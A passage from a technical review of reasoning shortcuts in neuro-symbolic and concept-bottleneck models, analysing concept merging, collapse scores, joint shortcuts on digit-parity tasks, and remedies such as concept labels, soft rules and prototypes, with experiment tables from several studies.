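Song and Hoehndorf tested BEARS on their six-concept version of BDD-OIA. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. With three extractors, the error was 0.184, compared with 0.346 for DeepProbLog. The ensemble was less overconfident about its concepts, but its concept F1 was no better (0.291 compared with 0.309).

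NeSyDM, by the same four researchers who studied the independence assumption, uses a single model instead. Its extractor is a masked diffusion model, which starts with all concepts blank and fills them in over several steps, each based on the values already chosen. In an ambiguous scene, it could first choose "no red light" with probability 0.5. The next step can then make "pedestrian" certain, because the label would be wrong without either concept. Many samples together will include both readings but not the combination with neither concept. Song and Hoehndorf describe the system but don't include it in their comparison.

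### Rules that count as evidence

Song and Hoehndorf's own method returns to the idea of adding expert rules, but treats them as evidence that a combination is unlikely instead of forbidding it. Each added rule j has a weight λⱼ, and vⱼ measures how strongly a combination of concepts violates it, from 0 to 1. The combination then gets the factor

exp(−β × sum of λⱼ × vⱼ over all added rules)

where β sets the overall strength. Training multiplies the extractor's probability for each combination by this factor. It then maximises the share of the total that belongs to combinations with the correct label.

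In their worked example, the added rule is that a light is not red and green at once. With β and λ both at 1, a combination that violates it gets a factor of e^−1, or 0.37, and all others get 1. Now take a pedestrian who crosses while the car's light is green:

| Learned concepts | Action | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, green light (correct) | stop | 1 |
| red light, green light | stop | 0.37 |
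| red light only | stop | 1 |

The rule counts against the second reading but not the third, in which the model also drops the green light. Added rules of this kind therefore discourage only those shortcuts that produce implausible combinations.

They also work only while the extractor is uncertain. Once it puts all its probability on one combination with the correct label, that combination makes up the total and the factor cancels out. Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge this and describe the effect as a bias that acts before the extractor becomes certain.

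On the six-concept driving task, they compared the method with several others over ten runs each:

| Method | Label accuracy | Concept F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.346 |
| BEARS, three extractors | 0.767 | 0.291 | 0.184 |
| added rules as strict constraints | 0.766 | 0.330 | 0.340 |
| added rules as soft evidence | 0.768 | 0.362 | 0.351 |
| full concept labels | 0.770 | 0.456 | 0.126 |

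Label accuracy is nearly the same in every row, so it doesn't show which model has better concepts. Soft rules closed about a third of the gap in concept F1 between DeepProbLog and the model with full concept labels. They did not reduce overconfidence; BEARS was the least overconfident of the methods without concept labels. Even full concept labels gave an F1 of only 0.456, so part of the error has causes other than shortcuts. All these models used stored image features, which may not contain enough detail.

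Song and Hoehndorf don't report a collapse score, so it is unclear whether soft rules reduced merging. The higher F1 could also come from fewer swaps or fewer ordinary errors. They also didn't test the driving models under changed traffic rules.

Making rules soft does protect the model from bad ones. A wrong strict rule can give a real scene a probability of zero, and the model then can't learn from that scene. A wrong soft rule only makes the scene less likely, but it can still push the model towards a shortcut if it happens to favour one. In a test on digit addition, the concepts moved further towards a shortcut as the weight of such a rule increased.

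The method also depends on finding rules that hold in the data. Song and Hoehndorf accepted a rule only if fewer than 5 percent of the real concept annotations violated it, so checking a rule requires annotated images. For the original 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, they found no rule that the annotations supported, so they added none.

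## Odd or even sums: merging when the reasoning is learned too

In most of the tasks so far, a person supplied the rules. A concept-bottleneck model learns them from the same labels as its concepts, so it can get the rules wrong too. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues study this problem with the MNIST-SumParity task. The input is a pair of handwritten digits, and the label is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The same network processes each digit separately, and the inference layer must learn how the two digits determine the label. The 42,000 training examples cover all 100 pairs of digits.

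### Two digits are enough

The label depends only on which of the two digits are odd, so an extractor can reduce the ten digits to two values:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The learned sum is odd exactly when the true sum is, so every label is right. The model uses two of the ten values, which gives Cls = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. No model that gets every label right can score higher, because it needs at least one value for even digits and one for odd digits.

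This shortcut works even if a person supplies the rule. A model that learns its own rule can go further and replace the sum by a difference. To show this, Bortolotti and colleagues removed from the training data all pairs in which an even digit comes first and an odd one second:

| True digits | Learned digits | Correct label | Difference of the learned digits | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
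| even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| even, odd | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | no |

For a 4 followed by a 7, the difference is −1, which is not a valid label. Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that a model with the same two learned digits and the original rule would still get this pair right, so merging alone doesn't cause the error.

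A bottleneck model trained on this biased set had a label F1 of 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. The correct answer for the missing pairs is always "odd", and the model can only output 0 or 1, so it must have answered "even" almost every time. It behaved as if a sum were odd only when the first digit is odd and the second even.

### Which wrong names matter

If a model has neither concept labels nor a fixed rule, nothing ties a learned concept to a particular name. For ordinary addition, Bortolotti and colleagues print the rule table of a trained bottleneck model, which implies this mapping:

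| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned digit | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Every digit has the wrong name, but the rule table compensates. It gives 0 as the sum of 7 and 7, and 8 as the sum of 0 and 0. Correcting the names turns the table into ordinary addition.

Such a model has the intended semantics. This means that its learned concepts equal the true ones apart from their order and an invertible relabelling, and that its inference layer undoes both changes before applying the true rule. In symbols, let α map each true concept vector g to a learned one, let β map each learned vector c to a label, and let β* be the true rule. Then

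α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

where P reorders the concepts and ψ relabels the values of each concept one to one.

A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. Its concepts, its rule, or both can be wrong.

If a model has only swapped its digits, the Hungarian algorithm recovers the correct names from some annotated inputs. If the model has reduced the digits to odd and even, the algorithm can match the learned 0 to only one of the five even digits, say 4. The model then labels every even digit as 4, so its recall for 4 is 1 and its precision is 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33. One odd digit gets the same score and the other eight digits get 0, so macro F1 is 2 × 0.33 / 10 = 0.07. As in the driving example, neither renaming the concepts nor improving the inference layer can undo the merge.

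### Counting the joint shortcuts

When the rule is fixed, each shortcut is a remapping of the concepts. When the model learns the rule too, each remapping can occur with many different rules, and the count becomes

(number of pairs (α, β) with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data) − (number of pairs with the intended semantics)

For digits limited to 0, 1 and 2, the count can be done by hand. The rule is then a table with nine entries, one for each pair of learned digits. The extractor can't merge an even digit with an odd one, since 0 + 0 is even and 0 + 1 is odd. That leaves two cases:

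- The extractor keeps all three digits apart, which it can do in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The training data then determine all nine entries of the rule table, so there are 6 solutions, all with the intended semantics.
- The extractor merges 0 and 2, which it can do in 3 × 2 = 6 ways. Only four entries are then in use, and each of the other five can be 0 or 1. This gives 6 × 2^5 = 192 solutions, all of them shortcuts.

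The two learned digits can also trade places, which doubles both numbers to 12 intended solutions and 384 shortcuts. The same calculation for more digits gives:

| Digits | Shortcuts with the rule fixed | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused rule entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 110,592 | 120 |
| 0 to 4 | 359 | about 116 million | 1,480 |

These numbers agree with the partly approximate counts that Bortolotti and colleagues obtained with an extended version of countrss. (They describe the second row as covering the digits 0 to 4, but their count fits 0 to 3.)

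Every joint shortcut in the table merges digits. If an extractor keeps the digits distinct and training covers all pairs, the labels fully determine the rule. Swapping is therefore harmless in this task, and preventing merging would be enough to recover both the digits and the rule.

### When correct concepts are guaranteed

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model has the intended semantics if it fits the training labels as well as possible and four conditions hold. The first two, also assumed in the XOR count, are that the input determines the true concepts and that the true concepts determine the label. The third is that the task has no joint shortcuts that map each concept vector to a single value. The fourth, called extremality, concerns the inference layer.

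Extremality means that hesitating between two concept vectors with different labels never pays off. The layer must be less confident about a mixture of the two than about at least one of them alone. In symbols, for any concept vectors c and c′ with different most likely labels and any λ between 0 and 1 (exclusive),

max ω(λc + (1 − λ)c′) < max(max ω(c), max ω(c′))

where ω gives the probability of each label, and max ω is the probability of the most likely one. Suppose DeepProbLog is certain of "odd" for c and of "even" for c′. For an equal mixture, it gives each label a probability of 0.5, which satisfies the condition.

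An inference layer with a hard threshold can violate it. In the earlier leakage example, such a layer could turn a score of 0.3 for "red light" into "stop" with full certainty. This intermediate score then acts as an extra concept value, which a count of single-valued solutions doesn't include.

DeepProbLog always satisfies extremality, but a bottleneck model with learned weights may not. In one bottleneck model trained on addition, the researchers found that the condition held for 95 percent of the combinations they checked and was violated by at most 0.0014 for the rest.

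### What the trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues compared six systems, with five runs each and no concept labels. Only DeepProbLog received the true rule. The bottleneck model learned a weight for every pair of digits, because a linear layer can't compute whether a sum is odd. Deep Symbolic Learning fills in a truth table using fuzzy logic. The researchers also built a version that uses probabilistic logic, and combined it with the BEARS ensemble, in which several extractors share one table. The sixth system, a self-explaining neural network, computes new weights for every input and has a reconstruction penalty.

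Ordinary addition served as a control, because it has no joint shortcuts when training covers all pairs. All six systems had a collapse score of 0.01 on this task. The bottleneck model recovered both the digits (F1 of 0.99) and the rule (1.00), but only with an entropy term. Without the term, its label F1 was still 0.98, but its concept F1 fell to 0.74 and its rule F1 to 0.37. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only models with the best possible fit, because the fit was worse without the term.

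On MNIST-SumParity, no system recovered the digits:

| System | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Cls | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule supplied) | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| bottleneck model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| probabilistic version | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| BEARS ensemble | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| self-explaining network | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

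Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic version have exactly the collapse score and concept F1 calculated above for a model that only distinguishes odd from even.

To obtain rule F1, the researchers renamed the true digits according to the Hungarian matching, fed them to the inference layer and checked the resulting labels. When a model uses only two learned digits, training determines 4 of the 100 entries in the rule table. If the other 96 are right half the time, 52 percent of the labels are correct, which is close to the scores of the most strongly merged models. Their low rule F1 therefore results mostly from merging. Even a perfect rule table could score at chance, because the matching assigns the eight unused digits arbitrarily.

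The self-explaining network used all ten digits but still confused many of them. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its low collapse score to its flexible inference layer rather than reconstruction, but in an appendix they credit both.

They also tested three systems on Clevr, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, here with two to four objects that differ in shape, colour, material and size. Three rules define the classes. One of them, for example, requires a large cube and a large cylinder. Label F1 was 0.99 for all three systems:

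| System on Clevr | Concept F1 | Cls | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule supplied) | 0.25 | 0.57 | – |
| bottleneck model | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| probabilistic version of Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

Some merging is expected, because six of the eight colours appear in no rule and a model can merge them without penalty. The rule scores come from randomly chosen combinations of concepts, many of which may not resemble any training scene.

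On the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA, the bottleneck model had a collapse score of only 0.06, compared with 0.88 for DeepProbLog, although their concept F1 was nearly the same (0.43 and 0.44). The researchers conclude that the bottleneck model did not merge concepts, but the score doesn't establish this, because stray errors also lower it. They also suspect that the model's poor fit (a label F1 of 0.62) kept the score low, and that a penalty favouring fewer non-zero weights in the inference layer would increase merging, but they did not test this.

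### Which remedies worked

On the biased training set, Bortolotti and colleagues gave the bottleneck model two kinds of additional supervision. Concept labels train the extractor, while rule examples feed true digits directly to the inference layer together with the correct label. The table shows label F1:

| Additional supervision | Pairs of the kinds in training | Missing pairs (even, odd) |
|---|---|---|
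| none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| rule examples | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels were not enough because a model that recognises every digit still has no training data for 25 entries of its rule table.

The failure of the rule examples is harder to explain. Under the true rule, an odd digit followed by an even one has an odd sum only if one of the two learned digits is odd and the other even. Reversing their order doesn't change the sum, so the missing pairs would also be classified correctly. A score of 0.01 suggests that the inference layer did not apply the true rule to those pairs, even though the researchers report full supervision of the rule.

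With both kinds of supervision, rule F1 on the missing pairs was 0.69 ± 0.27, and they conclude from this that the model still lacked the intended semantics. That conclusion may be too strict. The correct answer is "odd" for all 25 pairs, and if the score averages over both possible answers, a single wrong entry lowers it from 1 to 0.49. Two perfect runs and three with one error each would average 0.69.

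The researchers then tested remedies for the bottleneck model on the unbiased task, with different amounts of concept labels and rule examples:

| Remedy | Merging | Digits and rule |
|---|---|---|
| concept labels | reduced | improved |
| rule examples | no clear benefit | no clear benefit |
| entropy term | no clear benefit | no clear benefit |
| reconstruction | no clear benefit | no clear benefit |
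| contrastive loss | reduced | no clear benefit |
| entropy, reconstruction and contrastive loss together | reduced | no clear benefit |

Rule examples can't prevent merging here, because reducing the digits to odd and even also works under the true rule. The contrastive loss consistently lowered the collapse score, both here and on Clevr. But the loss also pushes apart images of the same digit, so a lower score doesn't prove that the concepts are better.

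In theory, reconstruction can rule out merging. It may have failed here partly because its training weight was only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the contrastive loss and 1 for the entropy term. The paper doesn't report results for larger reconstruction weights on this task.

### Is simplicity bias the cause?

Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the merging to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest function that fits the data. Telling odd digits from even ones is simpler than recognising all ten. As evidence, they note that the models merged digits on MNIST-SumParity but not on ordinary addition, where merging would cause wrong labels.

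The same contrast could arise without any bias, because a random choice among the solutions of MNIST-SumParity would usually merge digits too. The expected collapse scores below are calculated for such a choice:

| What training picks at random | Expected Cls | Observed Cls |
|---|---|---|
| a remapping that fits the supplied rule | 0.33 | 0.36 (DeepProbLog) |
| a remapping that fits some learned rule | 0.27 | 0.66 to 0.80 (bottleneck model and both truth-table systems) |
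| a remapping together with a complete rule table | 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.80 (the same systems) |

The last two rows differ because merging leaves more entries in the rule table unused. Each unused entry can be 0 or 1, so each one doubles the number of tables that fit.

DeepProbLog's score is thus close to chance, although the researchers cite it as a sign of simplicity bias. On the biased training set, where exactly the same remappings fit, its score was only 0.08. It used about nine digits when two would have been enough, which is the opposite of what simplicity bias predicts.

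The bottleneck model's score of 0.66 is also close to what a random choice would give, if one counts complete rule tables. The model was trained with an entropy term that discourages merging, but without the term its score was only slightly higher, at 0.72.

Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic version, by contrast, used just two digits in practically every run, as their average of 0.80 and standard deviation of 0.01 show. Even when complete rule tables count, only 8 percent of random choices would use just two digits, and the probability of five in a row is about 1 in 300,000. Training clearly favoured the most strongly merged solution in these two systems. Simplicity bias would explain that, but so might the way they train their truth tables, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

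## Concept labels and prototypes: how far supervision prevents merging

When a bottleneck model learned to tell odd sums from even ones, concept labels reduced merging and improved the digits. They are expensive, however, so it matters how many a model needs and for which concepts. In *rsbench*, Bortolotti and colleagues compared systems trained without concept labels to a bottleneck model that had a few. It has a linear inference layer and received these annotations:

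| Task | Annotated examples | Annotated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| digit addition (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 100 | the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9 |
| coloured shapes (Kand-Logic) | 20 | red, square and circle |
| synthetic driving scenes (SDD-OIA) | about 700 | nine of 21, including all six reasons to stop |

The next table sets its scores beside those of DeepProbLog, which had no concept labels:

| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Cls |
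|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| digits | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| shapes | bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| shapes | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| driving | bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| driving | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The bottleneck model has the lower collapse score on every task, and Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to the concept labels.

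### Other explanations for the lower scores

The two models also differ in their inference layer, which only the bottleneck model has to learn. This difference may matter more than the labels, since even without concept labels, a bottleneck model had a collapse score of 0.06 on BDD-OIA, compared with 0.88 for DeepProbLog.

On shapes, Logic Tensor Networks also scored 0.00 without labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports 0.26 and 0.64 for two other versions of that system, again without labels, so the set-up alone can change the score greatly.

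The bottleneck model's result on shapes is weak evidence for another reason. Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer has a label F1 of 0.33. The bottleneck model scored 0.36, so it had barely learned the task. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect that a linear layer can't express the rule. If so, the extractor got little useful guidance from the answers, and they may have had little effect on whether it merged concepts.

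A model that read the four annotated digits perfectly and got the other six wrong would have a concept F1 of 0.40, close to the observed 0.44. A learned inference layer works whichever name each digit gets, so nothing in training ties the six unannotated digits to their correct names. The labels may have fixed the names of four digits without keeping the other six from merging.

The driving model still merged concepts. Its score of 0.68 means that the test images contained at least 0.68/0.32 = 2.1 different true concept vectors for every one it predicted. Its label F1 under the ambulance rules was 0.45, the lowest of the five models, but its inference layer had learned the old rules.

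### The same system with and without labels

A fairer test adds labels to a system and leaves its inference layer alone. In their 2023 experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, Marconato and colleagues annotated the digits 4 and 9. In theory, this is enough. In the earlier table of solutions, only one row leaves 4 as 4, and in the matching table for odd digits, only one row leaves 9 as 9. The two labels therefore reduce the 36 solutions to the correct one. (Marconato and colleagues put the number without labels at 49, but the equations allow only six solutions for each group of digits.)

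Andolfi and Giunchiglia later repeated the experiment for *Right for the Right Reasons* and measured collapse as well. Each cell gives concept F1, then Cls:

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| sums only | 0.04 / 0.67 | 0.04 / 0.68 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| with labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.71 |
| with an entropy term | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.08 |
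| with both | 0.96 / 0.03 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.01 |

Labels alone hardly reduced merging. With them, DeepProbLog got only 1 percent of the digits right, so it must have misread nearly all the 4s and 9s too. Only the correct solution fitted both the sums and the labels, but training did not reach it.

The entropy term favours the two solutions that use all ten digits (the correct one and the swap of even and odd digits), and the labels distinguish between them. This would explain why combining the entropy term with labels worked for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks.

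The Semantic Loss still used only about five digits. In this implementation, a separate neural layer predicts the sum, so the sum can be right even if the learned digits don't add up to it. Marconato and colleagues suspect that this extra flexibility made the remedies less effective.

They also added concept labels to DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA. Concept F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.61, while label F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.68. They did not report a collapse score, but their confusion matrices became closer to diagonal for every action except turning left, where the model still merged concept vectors.

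### How many labels full safety requires

A label for a concept vector forces the extractor to map that vector to itself. Suppose that n concept vectors share a label and that v of them have annotations. The remaining n − v can each still go to any of the n, which leaves n^(n − v) possibilities, and the possibilities for different labels multiply. For two-bit XOR:

| Annotated vectors | Solutions | Solutions without merging |
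|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 4 |
| 00 | 8 | 2 |
| 00 and 01 | 4 | 1 |
| 00, 01 and 11 | 2 | 1 |
| all four | 1 | 1 |

When 00 and 01 are annotated, the correct solution is the only one without merging. But an extractor can still merge vectors by mapping 10 to 01 or 11 to 00. Even when three vectors are annotated, it can merge the fourth with one of them. A single solution remains only when all four are annotated, and its graded scores can still leak information.

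In the driving example, a label for "pedestrian only" determines what the model predicts for those scenes, but the model can still predict "pedestrian only" for scenes with only a red light. The annotator therefore has to label all three combinations that lead to "stop". The scene with neither concept needs no concept label because "go" already identifies it.

The number of annotations needed grows quickly if the extractor can choose all its concepts jointly. For the addition of two digits, only 0 + 0 and 9 + 9 have a sum that no other ordered pair shares, so the other 98 pairs all need annotations. An extractor that reads each digit separately needs none if training covers all the pairs. On two-bit XOR, separate processing leaves only the correct solution and the one that flips both bits, and a single annotated image rules out the flip.

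The count assumes that a label for one concept vector holds for every image with that vector. In practice, a network could classify the annotated images correctly and misclassify others that show the same concept.

The choice of concepts to annotate also matters. With separate processing, MNIST-EvenOdd needs labels for one even and one odd digit, whereas labels for two even digits would leave all six solutions for the odd ones. The *rsbench* task with the digits 0 to 4 has two shortcuts, and both leave 0 and 1 unchanged. Labelling 0 or 1 therefore removes neither shortcut, while labelling 2, 3 or 4 removes both.

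Takemura and colleagues' repair procedure chooses labels on this principle, since each label it adds contradicts a shortcut the solver has found. If there are too many solutions to list, disagreement within an ensemble can show which objects to annotate, as it did for BEARS on coloured shapes. Bortolotti and colleagues plan to use their counting program for the same purpose.

### Comparing images to annotated examples

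Andolfi and Giunchiglia build the annotated images into the extractor itself. Their network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as its coordinates in an abstract space. The average embedding of a concept's annotated images is its prototype. For a new image with embedding z, the probability of concept c is

p(c | image) = exp(−‖z − prototype of c‖²) / (sum of the same expression over all competing concepts)

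where ‖…‖² is the squared distance. If an image is at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4, 3 from the one for 9 and much further from the others, the model gives it a probability of 0.88 of being a 4.

The rules then use these probabilities as usual. Training adjusts the network so that the rules produce the correct labels. If a concept has additional annotated images, training also adjusts the network so that it places those images near the concept's prototype. The prototypes move as the network changes.

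This should make merging harder. The network could classify every 4 as a 9 only by placing unannotated 4s closer to an annotated 9 than to an annotated 4, even though they look more like the 4. An ordinary network can learn the right output for one annotated 4 and still classify the others as 9s.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia support the design with a formula for how the label error changes an embedding. The gradient is

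2 × sum over c of (∂loss/∂p_c) × p_c × (prototype of c − average prototype)

where p_c is the probability of concept c, and the average weights each prototype by its probability. The factor p_c gives nearby prototypes more influence than distant ones. They argue that standard networks lack this property. But an ordinary output layer that turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function has a gradient of the same form, with freely learned weights in place of the prototypes. Any advantage must therefore come from tying those weights to annotated images.

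They also prove that annotating one image per concept can rule out as many solutions as annotating every image. The proof assumes that all images of a concept lie nearest to the same prototype, and that images of different concepts lie nearest to different ones. This assumption already excludes merging, so the proof shows only that a few labels can correct the concepts' names. Experiments are needed to test whether prototypes prevent merging.

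### One annotated image per digit

On MNIST-EvenOdd, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated ten images, one for each digit, and compared several ways to use them. Each cell again gives concept F1, then Cls, averaged over ten runs:

| Use of the ten images | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 / 0.67 | 0.04 / 0.68 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| extra loss during training | 0.15 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.49 |
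| training on them first | 0.55 / 0.32 | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.39 / 0.45 |
| both | 0.81 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.17 | 0.64 / 0.24 |
| prototypes | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 |

With prototypes, the concept accuracy of Logic Tensor Networks rose from 13 to 95 percent, and their collapse score fell from about 80 percent to zero. Concept F1 also rose to 0.95, so the lower collapse score reflects better concepts, not just stray predictions in more columns.

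The models in the middle three rows had the same annotated images plus many altered copies, such as rotated or shifted ones. When they used the images both before and during training, concept F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which suggests that some runs found the correct digits and others did not. With prototypes, the standard deviation was at most 0.04.

The prototypes may not account for all of the improvement, because these models also used a different network from the others. Label F1 for the Semantic Loss got worse, falling from 0.99 to 0.74, although label accuracy was still 0.97. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute this to its training objective, which allows occasional wrong labels.

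### Shapes with matched extractors

The comparison on Kand-Logic is more closely controlled. Here, all models in the table below received the objects one at a time and had separate extractors for shape and colour. The annotations covered one object for each of the nine combinations of shape and colour. The cells give concept F1, then Cls:

| Use of the nine objects | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
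|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 0.73 | 0.22 / 0.64 |
| extra loss during training | 0.68 / 0.37 | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| training on them first | 0.91 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 |
| prototypes | 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.92 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 |

Training the extractors on the annotated objects first, again with altered copies, prevented merging about as well as prototypes did. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the small gap to how uniform the shapes look. Red squares vary much less than handwritten 4s, so a few examples represent them well.

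Prototypes did improve DeepProbLog's answers. Its label F1 was 0.99 with prototypes, compared with 0.80 when the extractors were only pretrained on the annotated objects. Without annotations it was 0.33, the score a model gets by always giving the same answer. In *rsbench*, DeepProbLog reached 0.87 without concept labels, so the unannotated models here are an unusually weak baseline.

In the same experiment, labels were more effective when shape and colour had separate extractors. When one network predicted both, training DeepProbLog on the annotated objects first gave a concept F1 of only 0.58. With separate extractors, the same annotations gave 0.91. Without annotations, using separate extractors made almost no difference (0.26 and 0.25).

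If a concept has no annotated image, its prototype starts at a random point near the average of the known prototypes. This requires annotations for at least two of the competing concepts, such as two of the three colours. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no annotation, and to 0.42 when two had none. Although 0.42 is still better than 0.25, the method works well only with at least one annotated image of every concept.

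### Smaller gains on real driving scenes

For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts and tested DeepProbLog with a separate extractor for each concept:

| Use of the 126 images | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Cls | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| extra loss during training | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| training on them first | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
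| prototypes | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Prototypes more than halved the collapse score and doubled concept F1, but 0.16 is still very low, and the gain of 0.08 is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. Label F1 fell by a third. (Marconato and colleagues reported a concept F1 of 0.39 for DeepProbLog without labels on this dataset, so the two studies may compute the score differently.)

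The lower collapse score does not prove that the model merged fewer concepts. A concept is present in only 12 percent of the training images on average, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right about 88 percent of the time. The model with prototypes was right 60 percent of the time, so it often predicted concepts that were absent. Such errors produce many different vectors and lower the score, as with the stray predictions discussed earlier.

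A small number of concept labels can lose their effect as the number of unannotated images grows. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia kept the same annotated driving images but added more unannotated ones, a standard DeepProbLog model with concept labels merged concepts more and its concept F1 fell. The model with prototypes was much less sensitive to the added images.

### When the annotations are wrong

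A model can learn from concept labels only what the annotators recorded. Marconato and colleagues trace the remaining collapse for left turns to poor annotations. In many images where turning left was correct, the concepts that would justify the turn were labeled absent, so the models learned to predict them as absent.

The pedestrian labels have a similar problem. The annotations in BDD-OIA record reasons for an action, so they can omit a pedestrian who is clearly visible. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two images of people crossing in front of the car. The annotation includes the pedestrians in the image where they are the only reason to stop, but omits them in the one where the traffic light is also red. Only 116 of about 16,000 training images have a label for a pedestrian in the way.

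A model that reproduced such annotations perfectly would have learned the concept "pedestrian who is the reason for stopping" rather than "pedestrian". At a red light with people on the crossing, it would label the red light but not the pedestrians. An ambulance that applied the emergency rule to those concepts would then drive on while people were still on the crossing.

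## Bottleneck models trained on concept labels: leakage between concepts

Even with correct annotations for every concept in every image, a bottleneck model can still mix its concepts, because its inference layer usually receives graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model has two concepts, A and B, and gives A these scores:

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 0.9 | 0.7 |
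| A absent | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model always classifies A correctly. If it also always classifies B correctly, its concept F1 is 1 and its Cls is 0. But A's score alone reveals whether B is present, and the inference layer can use this information.

Concept labels discourage such scores but don't rule them out. The usual penalty for giving a score s to a concept that is present is −ln s, which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.36 for 0.7. If the model used 0.99 and 0.97 instead, the penalties would be only 0.01 and 0.03, and the two values would still reveal B. Some inference layers receive the logit of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)). With this change in scores, the difference between the two logits shrinks only from 1.35 to 1.12.

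### Three independent concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They drew three numbers, x, y and z, independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The three concepts were whether each number is positive, and the label was whether at least two of them are. The model's input was seven features computed from the numbers. They trained its extractor and inference layer jointly on 2,000 examples with labels for all three concepts.

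They then measured how well each score predicted each concept, using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a random input with the concept has a higher score than a random input without it. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for guessing. Since the concepts are independent, a pure score would have an AUC of about 0.5 for the other two:

| True concept | Score for x | Score for y | Score for z |
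|---|---|---|---|
| x is positive | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| y is positive | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| z is positive | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The label may account for most of the excess. Suppose the score for x depends only on x and the label. It is always higher when x is positive, and among inputs with the same sign of x, it is higher when the label is "yes". Its AUC for y would still be 0.625, because a positive y makes "yes" more likely.

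Leakage increased when the researchers removed z from the list of concepts. The scores for x and y then predicted z with an AUC of about 0.75, and the model's AUC for the label was 0.999. A network given the true values of x and y reached only 0.875. Adding a third score without a concept label, so that the model could represent z separately, did not solve the problem. That score's AUC for z averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs.

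Leakage can also occur without joint training. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained an extractor on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained neither digit. Both concepts were therefore absent from every image, so their true values gave no information about the label, which was whether the digit was odd or even. An inference layer trained afterwards on the extractor's scores still got 69 percent of the labels right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, so it carries information about the image even when the concept is absent.

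### Oracle and niche impurity scores

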